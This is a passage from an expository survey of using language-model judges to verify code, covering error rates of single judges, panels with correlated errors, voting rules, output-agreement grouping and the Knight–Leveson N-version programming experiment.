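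Removing the comments keeps false ones, like the one about `round` in the RM-Bench answer, from misleading the judge, but it also removes accurate comments that help. On average, the judges in CodeJudgeBench were about one percentage point less accurate without comments. Running the code avoids this tradeoff because comments don't affect the output.

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, compared asking a model whether a program is correct with having it write tests for the program. Both methods struggled on harder problems, and combining them consistently beat using either one alone. This is some evidence that they fail on different programs, since combining them would gain nothing if they always failed together.

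### Judging one program: the older models

A pair always contains a correct program, which real code review does not guarantee. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) had models judge single programs instead. It used CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python functions with descriptions, tests and human-written reference solutions. Eight models wrote their own versions of the functions, then judged all of these and the human-written ones from the description and the code alone. A program counted as correct if it passed the tests.

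GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, was the best of the eight.

| GPT-4-turbo as judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts incorrect functions | 50% | 35% |
| Rejects correct functions | 28% | 54% |

It was too lenient in Java and too strict in Python. Its verdict was weak evidence of correctness in both languages, since it approved correct Java functions only 22 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and correct Python functions only 11 points more often. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, approved 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a function was correct. Switching among four prompts made little difference. One of them came from CodeJudge, an early system in which Tong and Zhang (2024) guided a model through a slow analysis before it gave its verdict.

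Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the wrong verdicts to find their causes. When judges accepted incorrect code, they had most often missed a bug (37% of cases), such as a missing check for null values that the description explicitly required. In another 32%, the function needed something from the surrounding project that the judge could not see, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. When judges rejected correct code, the most common cause (33%) was hallucination, in which the judge criticised statements that were not in the function or complained that a requirement was missing when the code met it. In another 19%, the judge misread what a statement does.

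A follow-up experiment tested whether correct approvals came from understanding. It used 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had approved, and created two variants of each. One had an inserted bug, and the other behaved exactly like the original but was written slightly differently, for example with a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop or with a renamed variable. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the variants with bugs, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java variants and 36% of the harmless Python ones.

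### The apparent bias against human code

Crupi and colleagues also report that the judges underrate human-written code. They measure bias as the share of functions a judge approves minus the share that pass the tests, so a positive score means the judge is too generous. In Java, GPT-4-turbo's bias was between +0.19 and +0.41 on each model's code and −0.47 on human code. They suggest that human code may look less natural to a language model.

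Much of that contrast follows from how they chose the functions. They had discarded every problem whose human-written solution failed its tests, so all the remaining human functions pass. Suppose that a share p of an author's functions pass. The bias score is then

(1 − p) × (false acceptance rate) − p × (false rejection rate).

Human code has p = 1, so the first term disappears and the score cannot be above zero. Using GPT-4-turbo's overall Java rates, an author with p = 0.3 would score about +0.27 and an author with p = 1 would score −0.28, even if the judge treated them identically.

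GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions (−0.47), but only 28% of all the correct Java functions (−0.28), which include the human ones. It may be biased against human-written code. Difficulty could also explain the gap, because the human solutions cover every problem in the set, while the correct model-written functions presumably come mostly from the easier ones. A fair test would compare correct human and model solutions to the same problem.

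### Judging one program: the models of 2026

Mahmud's study is the most recent, with all results from November 2026. It uses Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits as modules. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, and each pair has one correct and one incorrect module for the same specification. Twelve models saw one module at a time and had to call it correct or buggy without running a simulation, which serves as the test for Verilog code.

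The table gives results for half of the judges. Its last column applies Mahmud's error rates to an author whose modules are correct 80% of the time.

| Judge | Accepts incorrect modules | Rejects correct modules | Share of rejections that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 55% |
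| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 69% |

Eleven of the twelve models accepted at most 3.5% of the incorrect modules, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Mahmud cites an earlier study by Jin and Chen that found the same tendency in Python. If 80% of an author's modules are correct, a rejection by Claude Haiku 5.5 is strong evidence of a bug. A rejection by GPT-5.4 would be wrong more often than right, although its approval would be very reliable.

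The wrong rejections had much the same causes as those of the older models. Some judges invented requirements about timing or coding style. Others objected to legal but newer features of the language, or got its rules wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier because of this line:

```verilog
assign temp[i] = mul_b[i] ? mul_a << i : 'd0;
```

The code shifts the four-bit number `mul_a` left with `<< i` and stores the result in `temp[i]`, which has eight bits, so Verilog does the shift in eight bits. According to the judge, any bits shifted beyond the fourth would be lost. That would be true if the shift stood alone, but a single simulation would have shown that it is false here.

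The low false acceptance rates deserve some caution. Most of the incorrect modules came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model family well behind the strongest of 2026, and a stronger model's bugs would probably be harder to spot. The designs are short, at most 134 lines, and most of the reference solutions come from a public benchmark that the judges may have seen in training. The instructions also told the judges not to assume that valid code was functionally correct, which may have made them reject more code.

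How well judges do also depends on the kind of bug. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud compared real bugs made by models with artificial ones inserted by changing a single operator or value. Across 504 judgments of each kind, the twelve judges missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one 9 times. In Java, GPT-4-turbo similarly caught most of the inserted bugs but accepted half of the functions that were incorrect to begin with. Testing judges only on inserted bugs will therefore overstate how well they catch real ones.

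### Reasons before verdicts

Some of the over-rejection came from the standard answer format in Mahmud's study, which required judges to give the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't affect it. Gemma 4 called one module correct, then worked through its logic in the explanation and concluded that the module was buggy.

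Mahmud then had the judges give their reason before their verdict and told them to trace the logic step by step. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. For the three models that gained most, changing the order alone raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, and making both changes raised it by 13. Telling these models to trace the logic did not help on average if the verdict still came first. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

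The gain came with more missed bugs for some judges. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 59% to 19% of correct modules, but its false acceptances rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. It had been catching nearly every bug partly because it rejected most modules. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the code's author and on how much harm a missed bug would do.

A judge can also correctly reject a program for the wrong reason. Mahmud had two models check the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections. A third model broke ties, and a human reviewed the explanations marked false. In 94% of cases, the explanation named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. It rejected 74% of the incorrect modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset signal worked the wrong way, but neither mentioned the reset, and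 both objected to a legal construct instead.

For adjudication, a judge's explanation is often more useful than its verdict. If the explanation names a defect, someone can look for an input that triggers it.

### What a reference solution adds

Judging code should be easier for a model that can see a correct solution, because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models fill in 28 functions missing from the code of published research papers. It evaluated each answer with tests, human experts and a model judge that saw the reference solution.

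Across six set-ups (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, each with and without an agent), an average of 36% of answers passed the tests. Human experts considered 31% completely correct, and the judge considered 18% completely correct. For GPT-4.1 without an agent, the figures were 43%, 32% and 7%.

In nearly all the disagreements between the judge and the experts, the experts accepted the answer and the judge did not. Yan and colleagues attribute this severity to the reference solution, because the judge tended to mark answers down for differing from it. This is the same mistake as requiring the name `get_annotation` in a test, but it is harder to spot because nobody has written the requirement down.

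The experts were not a perfect standard either. According to Yan and colleagues, the experts sometimes called an unfamiliar but plausible solution logically correct even when its output was wrong. The tests had only about three cases per function, so some of the 36% may be false acceptances. With 28 tasks, each answer changes the result by 3.6 percentage points, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the judge's error than of its size.

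### Choosing among three patches

A judge can be useful even when its verdicts are far from reliable, because choosing among several attempts only requires doing better than chance. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 500 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose which of three patches to submit, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The judge was an older model than any of the three that wrote the patches.

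Their method deals with ties by using more of the information in a model's answer. When a model gives a score, it first assigns a probability to every possible score, and a conventional judge reports only the likeliest. Kwok and colleagues take the average weighted by probability:

score = Σ p(v) × v, summed over every possible score v.

Suppose a judge gives one patch a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another patch a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. A conventional judge reports 5 for both. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.6 and 4.9, so the second patch ranks higher. The full method uses 20 score levels, three criteria and eight repetitions.

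Breaking ties this way produces wrong answers as well as right ones. On one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the conventional judge tied 88 times out of 100 and preferred the correct attempt the other 12 times. The weighted average, on the same five-point scale, preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the incorrect one 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23. This is better than breaking the 88 ties at random when one attempt must be submitted. But the ties better reflected the judge's uncertainty, which matters when deciding whether to trust a single verdict.

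On SWE-bench Verified, the patches that the judge chose passed the tests on 78.2% of the tasks. Always submitting the patch from Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model, would have given 76.8%, and picking a patch at random would have given about 76.1%. A judge that always chose a passing patch when there was one would have reached 84.4%. The judge therefore solved 7 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 alone, out of a possible 38 more. It did better on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%. The highest possible score was 92.1%.

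The judge in these experiments saw the code and a record of everything the agent had done, including the output of commands. One of the three criteria was whether that record was free of signs of failure. In the database example, the correct attempt had run the old and new queries on the real database and compared the results, while the other had not. A judge can recognise that kind of difference even if it can't optimise a query itself.

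### Scoring judges by the tests they are supposed to check

Nearly all the error rates above come from studies in which researchers used tests to decide which programs were correct. A judge was therefore marked wrong if it found a bug the tests missed, and right if it overlooked that bug. These rates measure disagreement with the tests, and they equal the judge's true error rates only if the tests are right.

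Crupi and colleagues point this out, and they checked CoderEval before using it. For 59 of the 460 problems, the reference solution failed its own tests. For nine of the Java problems, an empty function passed, so a judge that correctly rejected it would have been marked wrong. For another 17 Java problems and one Python problem, a function that only returned a fixed value such as `null` or 0 passed. The researchers removed all 86 problems, but these checks catch only the most blatant failures of a test suite. When they later read through functions that had passed the tests but been rejected by the judges, they still found a few that were incorrect.

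CodeJudgeBench labels programs as correct or incorrect using LiveCodeBench's tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed those tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice website with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. If the "good" program were wrong in 40% of pairs, even a perfect judge would have to guess on those pairs. It would get about half of them right, for a total score of about 80%. The true share in CodeJudgeBench is unknown and probably varies by problem and by the program's author. The best judge scored 82% on the code-generation task, and incorrect labels likely account for some of the remaining 18%.

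The same goes for verdicts on SWE-bench patches. By the lower estimate given earlier, about 11% of passing patches on Verified were wrong. A perfect judge would reject them all, but a study that treated the test results as correct would report a false rejection rate of about 11%. It would also count a false acceptance whenever the judge approved a good patch that failed an unfair test. Kwok and colleagues' 78.2% and the ceiling of 84.4% also depend on those tests.

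Mahmud's audit found that in six of the benchmark's original 120 pairs, the supposedly incorrect module did the same job as the correct one. It failed only because of quirks of the simulator, such as a written delay that has no effect on the circuit's logic. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the twelve judges had apparently missed. Removing them cut Claude Haiku 5.5's false acceptance rate from 8.3% to 3.5%.

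Wrong labels account for a larger share of a good judge's apparent errors, just as faulty tests often account for a strong author's failures. One module that all twelve judges rejected remained in the benchmark, labeled correct. Its specification included a table of required outputs, and Mahmud found that the module contradicted the table in one place, although it passed its tests. The judges had read the specification correctly, but the results still count twelve false rejections. With the standard answer format, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two of the 114 modules labeled correct, and this was one of them.

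## Votes among several model judges

A vote among five judges that are each right 80% of the time should be more accurate than a single verdict, unless the judges often get the same programs wrong. How much more trust agreement among twelve judges deserves, as on that Verilog module, also depends on how often they are wrong together.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for a panel is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each judge is right more often than not and that the judges err independently, so one judge's mistake about a program doesn't change the chance that another judge is wrong about it. If both assumptions hold, a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows.

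For five judges that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five judges are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. With three such judges, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with nine it is right 98.0% of the time. Adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of five judges is right only 32% of the time.

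A model judge can be right about most programs and still approve most of the incorrect ones. Suppose a judge approves 96% of correct programs and 75% of incorrect ones. If 92.5% of the programs are correct, it judges about 91% of them correctly. It rejects only 25% of the incorrect programs, however, and a majority vote of five independent judges like it rejects even fewer, about 10%.

### Judges that lean one way

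*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports similar numbers from a study at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on each of 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged every item of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models so that the researchers could check the judges against those labels.

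Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback items but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid items, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. About 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

A majority vote among the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected did better, catching 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid items. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges, so no way of counting votes could have caught them.

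The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. For the six models with human labels, the worst single judge's estimate was off by up to 17.6 percentage points, and the majority vote's by up to 14.8. Much of the majority's error came from missing or unreadable verdicts, which made up nearly 10% of the total, often because a judge had used the wrong format. A missing verdict counted against the feedback. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the majority's largest error fell to 4.8 points. The four-vote veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

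They got better results by correcting for the judges' leniency. Let g be the share of a model's feedback that is valid, a the share of valid items that a judge accepts, and b the share of invalid items that it accepts. Then

share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × b.

If a is 96%, b is 75% and the judge accepts 94% of a model's feedback, then g = (0.94 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 90.5%. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 judges and all 14 authors at once, and used the human labels to pin down the judges' error rates. Without any labels, the method was off by up to 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made it as good as the best vote, and labels for five brought the error down to 1.2 points. (That last figure averages six trials, each on the one labelled model left out, so it is a gentler measure than the largest error over all six.)

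The correction is unstable when a judge barely distinguishes valid from invalid feedback. In the example, a one-point change in the share accepted moves the estimate of g by almost five points. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates don't depend on who wrote the feedback, but the judges in CodeJudgeBench did much worse on some authors' code than on others'. Because the method corrects the overall score rather than individual verdicts, it can show that 9.5% of a benchmark's items are probably invalid, but not which ones.

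These judges assessed comments on programs rather than the programs themselves, and judges of code don't always err in the same direction. Most of the 2026 judges in Mahmud's Verilog study rejected too often. A team therefore has to test its own panel on cases with known answers to see whether it accepts or rejects too often.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

Errors are seldom independent either. A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this costs. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the average of their votes is about as precise as the average of

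n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. The formula follows from comparing variances. Averaging m independent votes divides the variance by m, but averaging n correlated votes only multiplies it by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Five votes at r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. However many judges join, the total never exceeds 1/r, which here is two.

The formula applies to averages and does not determine how often a majority is right. Two hypothetical panels illustrate this. Each has five judges that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two judges.

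In one panel, the judges all give the same verdict on half of the programs and vote independently on the rest, and the majority is right 87% of the time. In the other, every judge is right on the two-thirds of programs that are easy, but each has only a 40% chance of being right on the remaining third. That panel's majority is right 77% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Extra votes can't help with the easy programs, and on the hard ones they make a wrong majority more likely, because each judge is wrong more often than right.

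Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. (One needs labelled items to know which judge is best.)

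Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between them to 0.46.

Some of those errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, just as some of a code judge's apparent errors come from faulty tests. But even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli cautions that correlations may differ for code review.

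Choosing judges from different companies seems to help somewhat, though the size of the effect varies. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes their three votes worth about 1.2 independent ones.

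More capable models may have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for pairs from the same company, and higher for more accurate models even when the models came from different companies.

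That 60% matters when a judge works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is judging. It does not apply directly to a panel voting "correct" or "incorrect", where two judges that are both wrong about a program always give the same verdict. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that marked an answer right if it matched their own. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because the judge and the model it was judging had often made the same mistake, and underrated stronger ones. Shared mistakes can also make separately written programs agree, and *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) calls the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer a "shared-error floor".

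### Shared training and the case for specifications

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues against relying on model reviewers at all to check what code does. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs, both miss the same bug 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but closer to 20% of the time when they learned from similar data and have the same blind spots. And without a specification, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Using a model from another company reduces the overlap in blind spots but does not supply the missing specification.

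Zietsman therefore wants developers to write executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests. These tests would determine whether the code behaves correctly, and model reviewers would check what the tests can't express, such as whether a change fits the overall system design.

In the first of Zietsman's small experiments, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and contrary to expectation found every bug in every run. A later experiment used five functions that each broke a rule from a specialist field. Four reviewers (Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and Amazon Q) examined each function five times without a specification. One function violated a medical-coding rule about which codes can serve as the principal diagnosis, and no reviewer noticed this in any of the 20 runs.

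The judges disagreed about another function, which had the reserve fuel rules the wrong way round, requiring 45 minutes for jets and 30 for piston aircraft. Gemini caught the error in all five runs, but the other three judges missed it every time, and Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. A majority vote would have approved the code by three to one.

That case supports a common reply to Zietsman, that a diverse panel catches mistakes that individual members miss, but only if somebody acts on a single dissent. The case also covers only one of the five planted bugs, and two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models.

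The experiments are weaker evidence against judges that have a specification. Zietsman first gave the reviewer functions whose descriptions stated the specialist rule, but removed the descriptions after realising that they were themselves specifications. The reviewers then had to recall the fuel rule, whereas a judge in the sense used here would be given it. The tests also had an advantage, because whoever wrote them knew where each bug was. The results therefore show how much a missing requirement hinders review, but they don't show that a panel would miss a bug if it were given the rule.

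*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the benefit of diversity on a larger set: 30 pieces of software material (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors, produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

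Song's percentages count only the real errors found. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) also counted false alarms, in a comparison of five models on 150 code samples. Pooling all the findings from two models lowered the overall score, because the second model mostly repeated the first one's real findings and added false ones. No model found anything in 19 of the samples.

### Majority, unanimity and veto

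The voting rule determines which kind of error a panel makes more often. If approval must be unanimous, a single rejection blocks a program. Under the opposite rule, the panel rejects a program only if every judge does.

The table compares these rules for five judges that each accept 20% of incorrect programs and reject 20% of correct ones. The last two columns use the panel described earlier in which all five judges give the same verdict on half of the programs.

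| Rule for rejecting a program | False acceptance, independent | False rejection, independent | False acceptance, correlated | False rejection, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no panel | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One rejection is enough | 0.03% | 67% | 10% | 44% |
| Two rejections are enough | 0.7% | 26% | 10% | 23% |
| Majority rejects | 6% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| All five must reject | 67% | 0.03% | 44% | 10% |

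If one rejection is enough to block a program, a panel of independent judges accepts almost no incorrect programs but rejects two-thirds of the correct ones. With correlated judges, the same rule rejects fewer correct programs but also catches fewer incorrect ones. The false acceptance rate can't fall below 10%, because all five judges make the same mistake on that share of incorrect programs. Lowering the threshold from two rejections to one on this correlated panel barely reduces false acceptances and nearly doubles false rejections.

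Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the veto rule on real code in *Vibe Coding on Trial*. Six open models each wrote database queries for 82 tasks, 492 queries in all. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases. The six models then judged the queries, alone and in every possible committee, and a committee approved a query only if all its members did.

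Single judges varied widely. Some approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best committees of two or three kept almost all the correct queries and did slightly better at stopping incorrect ones. Committees of four or five let few incorrect queries through but also approved fewer correct ones, since an added member can veto a query but can't cause one to be approved. Less predictably, the choice of members mattered as much as their number, and committees that included the weaker models tended to do worst.

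Ullah and Serwadda prefer requiring unanimity because a wrong query can silently corrupt later work, while a rejected one only goes to a person for review. They did not test majority voting. Their argument depends on how many programs the panel sends to that person. Suppose an author writes 1,000 programs, 800 of them correct, and the independent judges in the table review them. If a single judge can veto a program, the panel sends 738 for review, and 73% of those are correct. A majority vote sends 235, of which 20% are correct, but it accepts 12 incorrect programs, while the single veto accepts almost none. If reviewers have time for only 250 programs, the veto is impractical, even though it looks safer.

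Whether a veto is a good rule also depends on which way the judges tend to err. It suits judges that rarely reject anything, like those in the Singapore study, but would be a poor rule for judges that already reject too many correct programs, as GPT-5.4 did in the Verilog study.

A majority vote evens out differences in strictness between judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) grades answers about office documents by majority vote of three models from different companies. It keeps all three judges partly because any two of them disagree often enough for the third to decide a meaningful share of cases. This shows that the third vote changes the grades, but not that it makes them more accurate.

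### Weighing reasons instead of votes

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) used a panel but did not settle its disagreements by voting. In the study, agents wrote finite-element programs, which simulate how structures bend and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. In 249 runs, an agent submitted a program that failed the benchmark's tests. To explain why the agent's own checks had not caught the problem, the researchers defined six kinds of failure, such as testing too few situations.

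Three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) read the record of each run and assigned every label that applied. They gave identical sets of labels in 104 of the 249 cases. The other 145 went to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, which saw the original record along with each judge's labels and reasons, but not the judges' names. It was told not to decide by majority vote, and it could add a label that all three judges had left out.

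The three judges gave identical sets of labels in 42% of cases. This is a strict measure of agreement, because a difference on any of the six labels sends a case to the adjudicator. If all three judges agreed on each label 86.5% of the time, and disagreements on different labels were unrelated, their sets would be identical in 42% of cases. On individual labels, the judges' agreement ranged from 0.55 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

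Counting votes in such cases can override evidence. If one judge points to the line where an agent changed its code after the last test, two judges that overlooked the line have given no evidence against it. But the fourth model can overlook the same things as the other three, and reading their reasons may lead it to repeat their mistakes. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth model may have misclassified cases. They also did not compare its labels with those a majority vote would have given, so the study doesn't show that this method is more accurate than voting.

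When judges disagree about whether code is correct, a computer can often check their reasons. If four judges approve a program and the fifth names an input on which it breaks the specification, running the program on that input settles the question regardless of the vote.

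## Agreement among separately written programs

Running the programs can also replace the vote. Behavioural agreement checks whether separately written programs produce the same outputs, so nobody has to supply verdicts or expected results. This makes it attractive for tasks without tests.

### Grouping programs by their outputs

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a number of programs for the same specification.
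2. Collect valid inputs from a model, a random generator or a benchmark.
3. Run every program on every input and record its outputs in order.
4. Put programs with identical records in the same group, and pick a program from the largest group.

The share of programs in the largest group is a measure of confidence. Programs that all crash or run out of time have identical records but no shared answer, so it makes sense to leave them out. If a specification allows several outputs, such as any of the shortest routes between two towns, correct programs can end up in different groups.

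Suppose the specification for the rounded mean requires rounding halves up, and a model writes 20 programs that use four methods among them. In the table, `mean` stands for `sum(xs) / len(xs)`.

| Method | Programs | [3, 4] | [1, 1, 3] | [2, 3] | [−3, −2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `round(mean)` | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| `math.floor(mean + 0.5)` | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| `int(mean)` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
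| `sum(xs) // len(xs)` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

Only the second method is correct. On the first two inputs it gives the same results as `round`, so the largest group has 16 programs, 11 of them wrong. The input [2, 3] separates the two methods, but the 11 programs that use `round` are still the largest group, and no further input will change that. The mistake is easy to make because the task says to round and Python has a function called `round`. The other four wrong programs split up, as expected, forming two pairs on [−3, −2].

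### Why correct programs should form the largest group

*UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the idea that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse": correct programs all return the same output for a given input, while incorrect ones can go wrong in many ways. The researchers used this to train a model without human-written examples. The model invented programming problems, and for each one it wrote about 100 tests and sampled 128 programs. The researchers dropped programs that ran successfully on fewer than 80% of the tests, then trained the model on one program from the largest group that returned the same outputs.

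They also state a theorem about n programs, sampled independently from a model, and m tests. It assumes that at least k of the programs are correct, with probability at least 1 − δ. It also assumes that any two incorrect programs give the same output on a test with probability at most p, where p is less than 1. If m is at least log(n/k)/(−log p), then the largest group contains only correct programs with probability at least

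1 − δ − n² × pᵐ.

Wu, Yang and colleagues give no proof, but the last term is easy to interpret. If the tests are independent, two incorrect programs agree on all m of them with probability at most pᵐ. There are fewer than n² pairs among n programs, so the chance that at least one pair of incorrect programs agrees on every test is at most n² × pᵐ. If no such pair exists, no two incorrect programs share a group, and two correct programs are enough to outvote any incorrect one.

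With 128 programs and 100 tests, the guarantee depends heavily on p. The last term is about three in a million at p = 0.8 and 0.44 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.95 it is far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee can still be weak with the required number of tests. With ten correct programs and p = 0.9, the theorem requires only 25 tests, but it takes about 121 to bring the last term below 5%.

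The rounding example violates the assumption about p, because two programs that use `round` agree on every test. Independent sampling doesn't fix this. The 20 programs may well be independent draws from a model that uses `round` 55% of the time, and drawing 128 instead would then make the wrong group more likely to be the largest.

Another gap is that the theorem limits how often incorrect programs agree with each other, but not how often they agree with correct ones. A program that is wrong only on inputs the tests leave out will be grouped with the correct programs, as happened above before [2, 3] was added to the inputs. Also, the argument is about outputs, but the formal definition groups programs by which tests they pass. Two programs that fail the same test with different outputs therefore count as agreeing on that test, which makes it easier for wrong programs to be grouped together.

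The experiments offer only modest support for grouping by itself. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on programs from the largest output groups and another on programs picked at random from those that had run successfully. The first did better on four of ten benchmark scores, worse on four and the same on two. Their full method, which also considers how predictable each program's text is to the model, beat random choice on eight of the ten. These scores measure the trained models, so they are indirect evidence about whether the chosen programs were correct.

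### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers relied on the same argument long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and some Swedish railway signals ran pairs of programs and fell back to a safe state if the two disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. These methods depended on separately written programs failing independently.

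In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and they published the experiment in a journal in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

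The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

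Some of the shared mistakes were oversights in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which they had rewritten after problems in an earlier experiment, so programmers can evidently make the same mistakes even when the task is clear.

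Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students strongly criticized the result. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990. The critics said the student programmers in the experiment had used a "casual programming process" and argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, the critics found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

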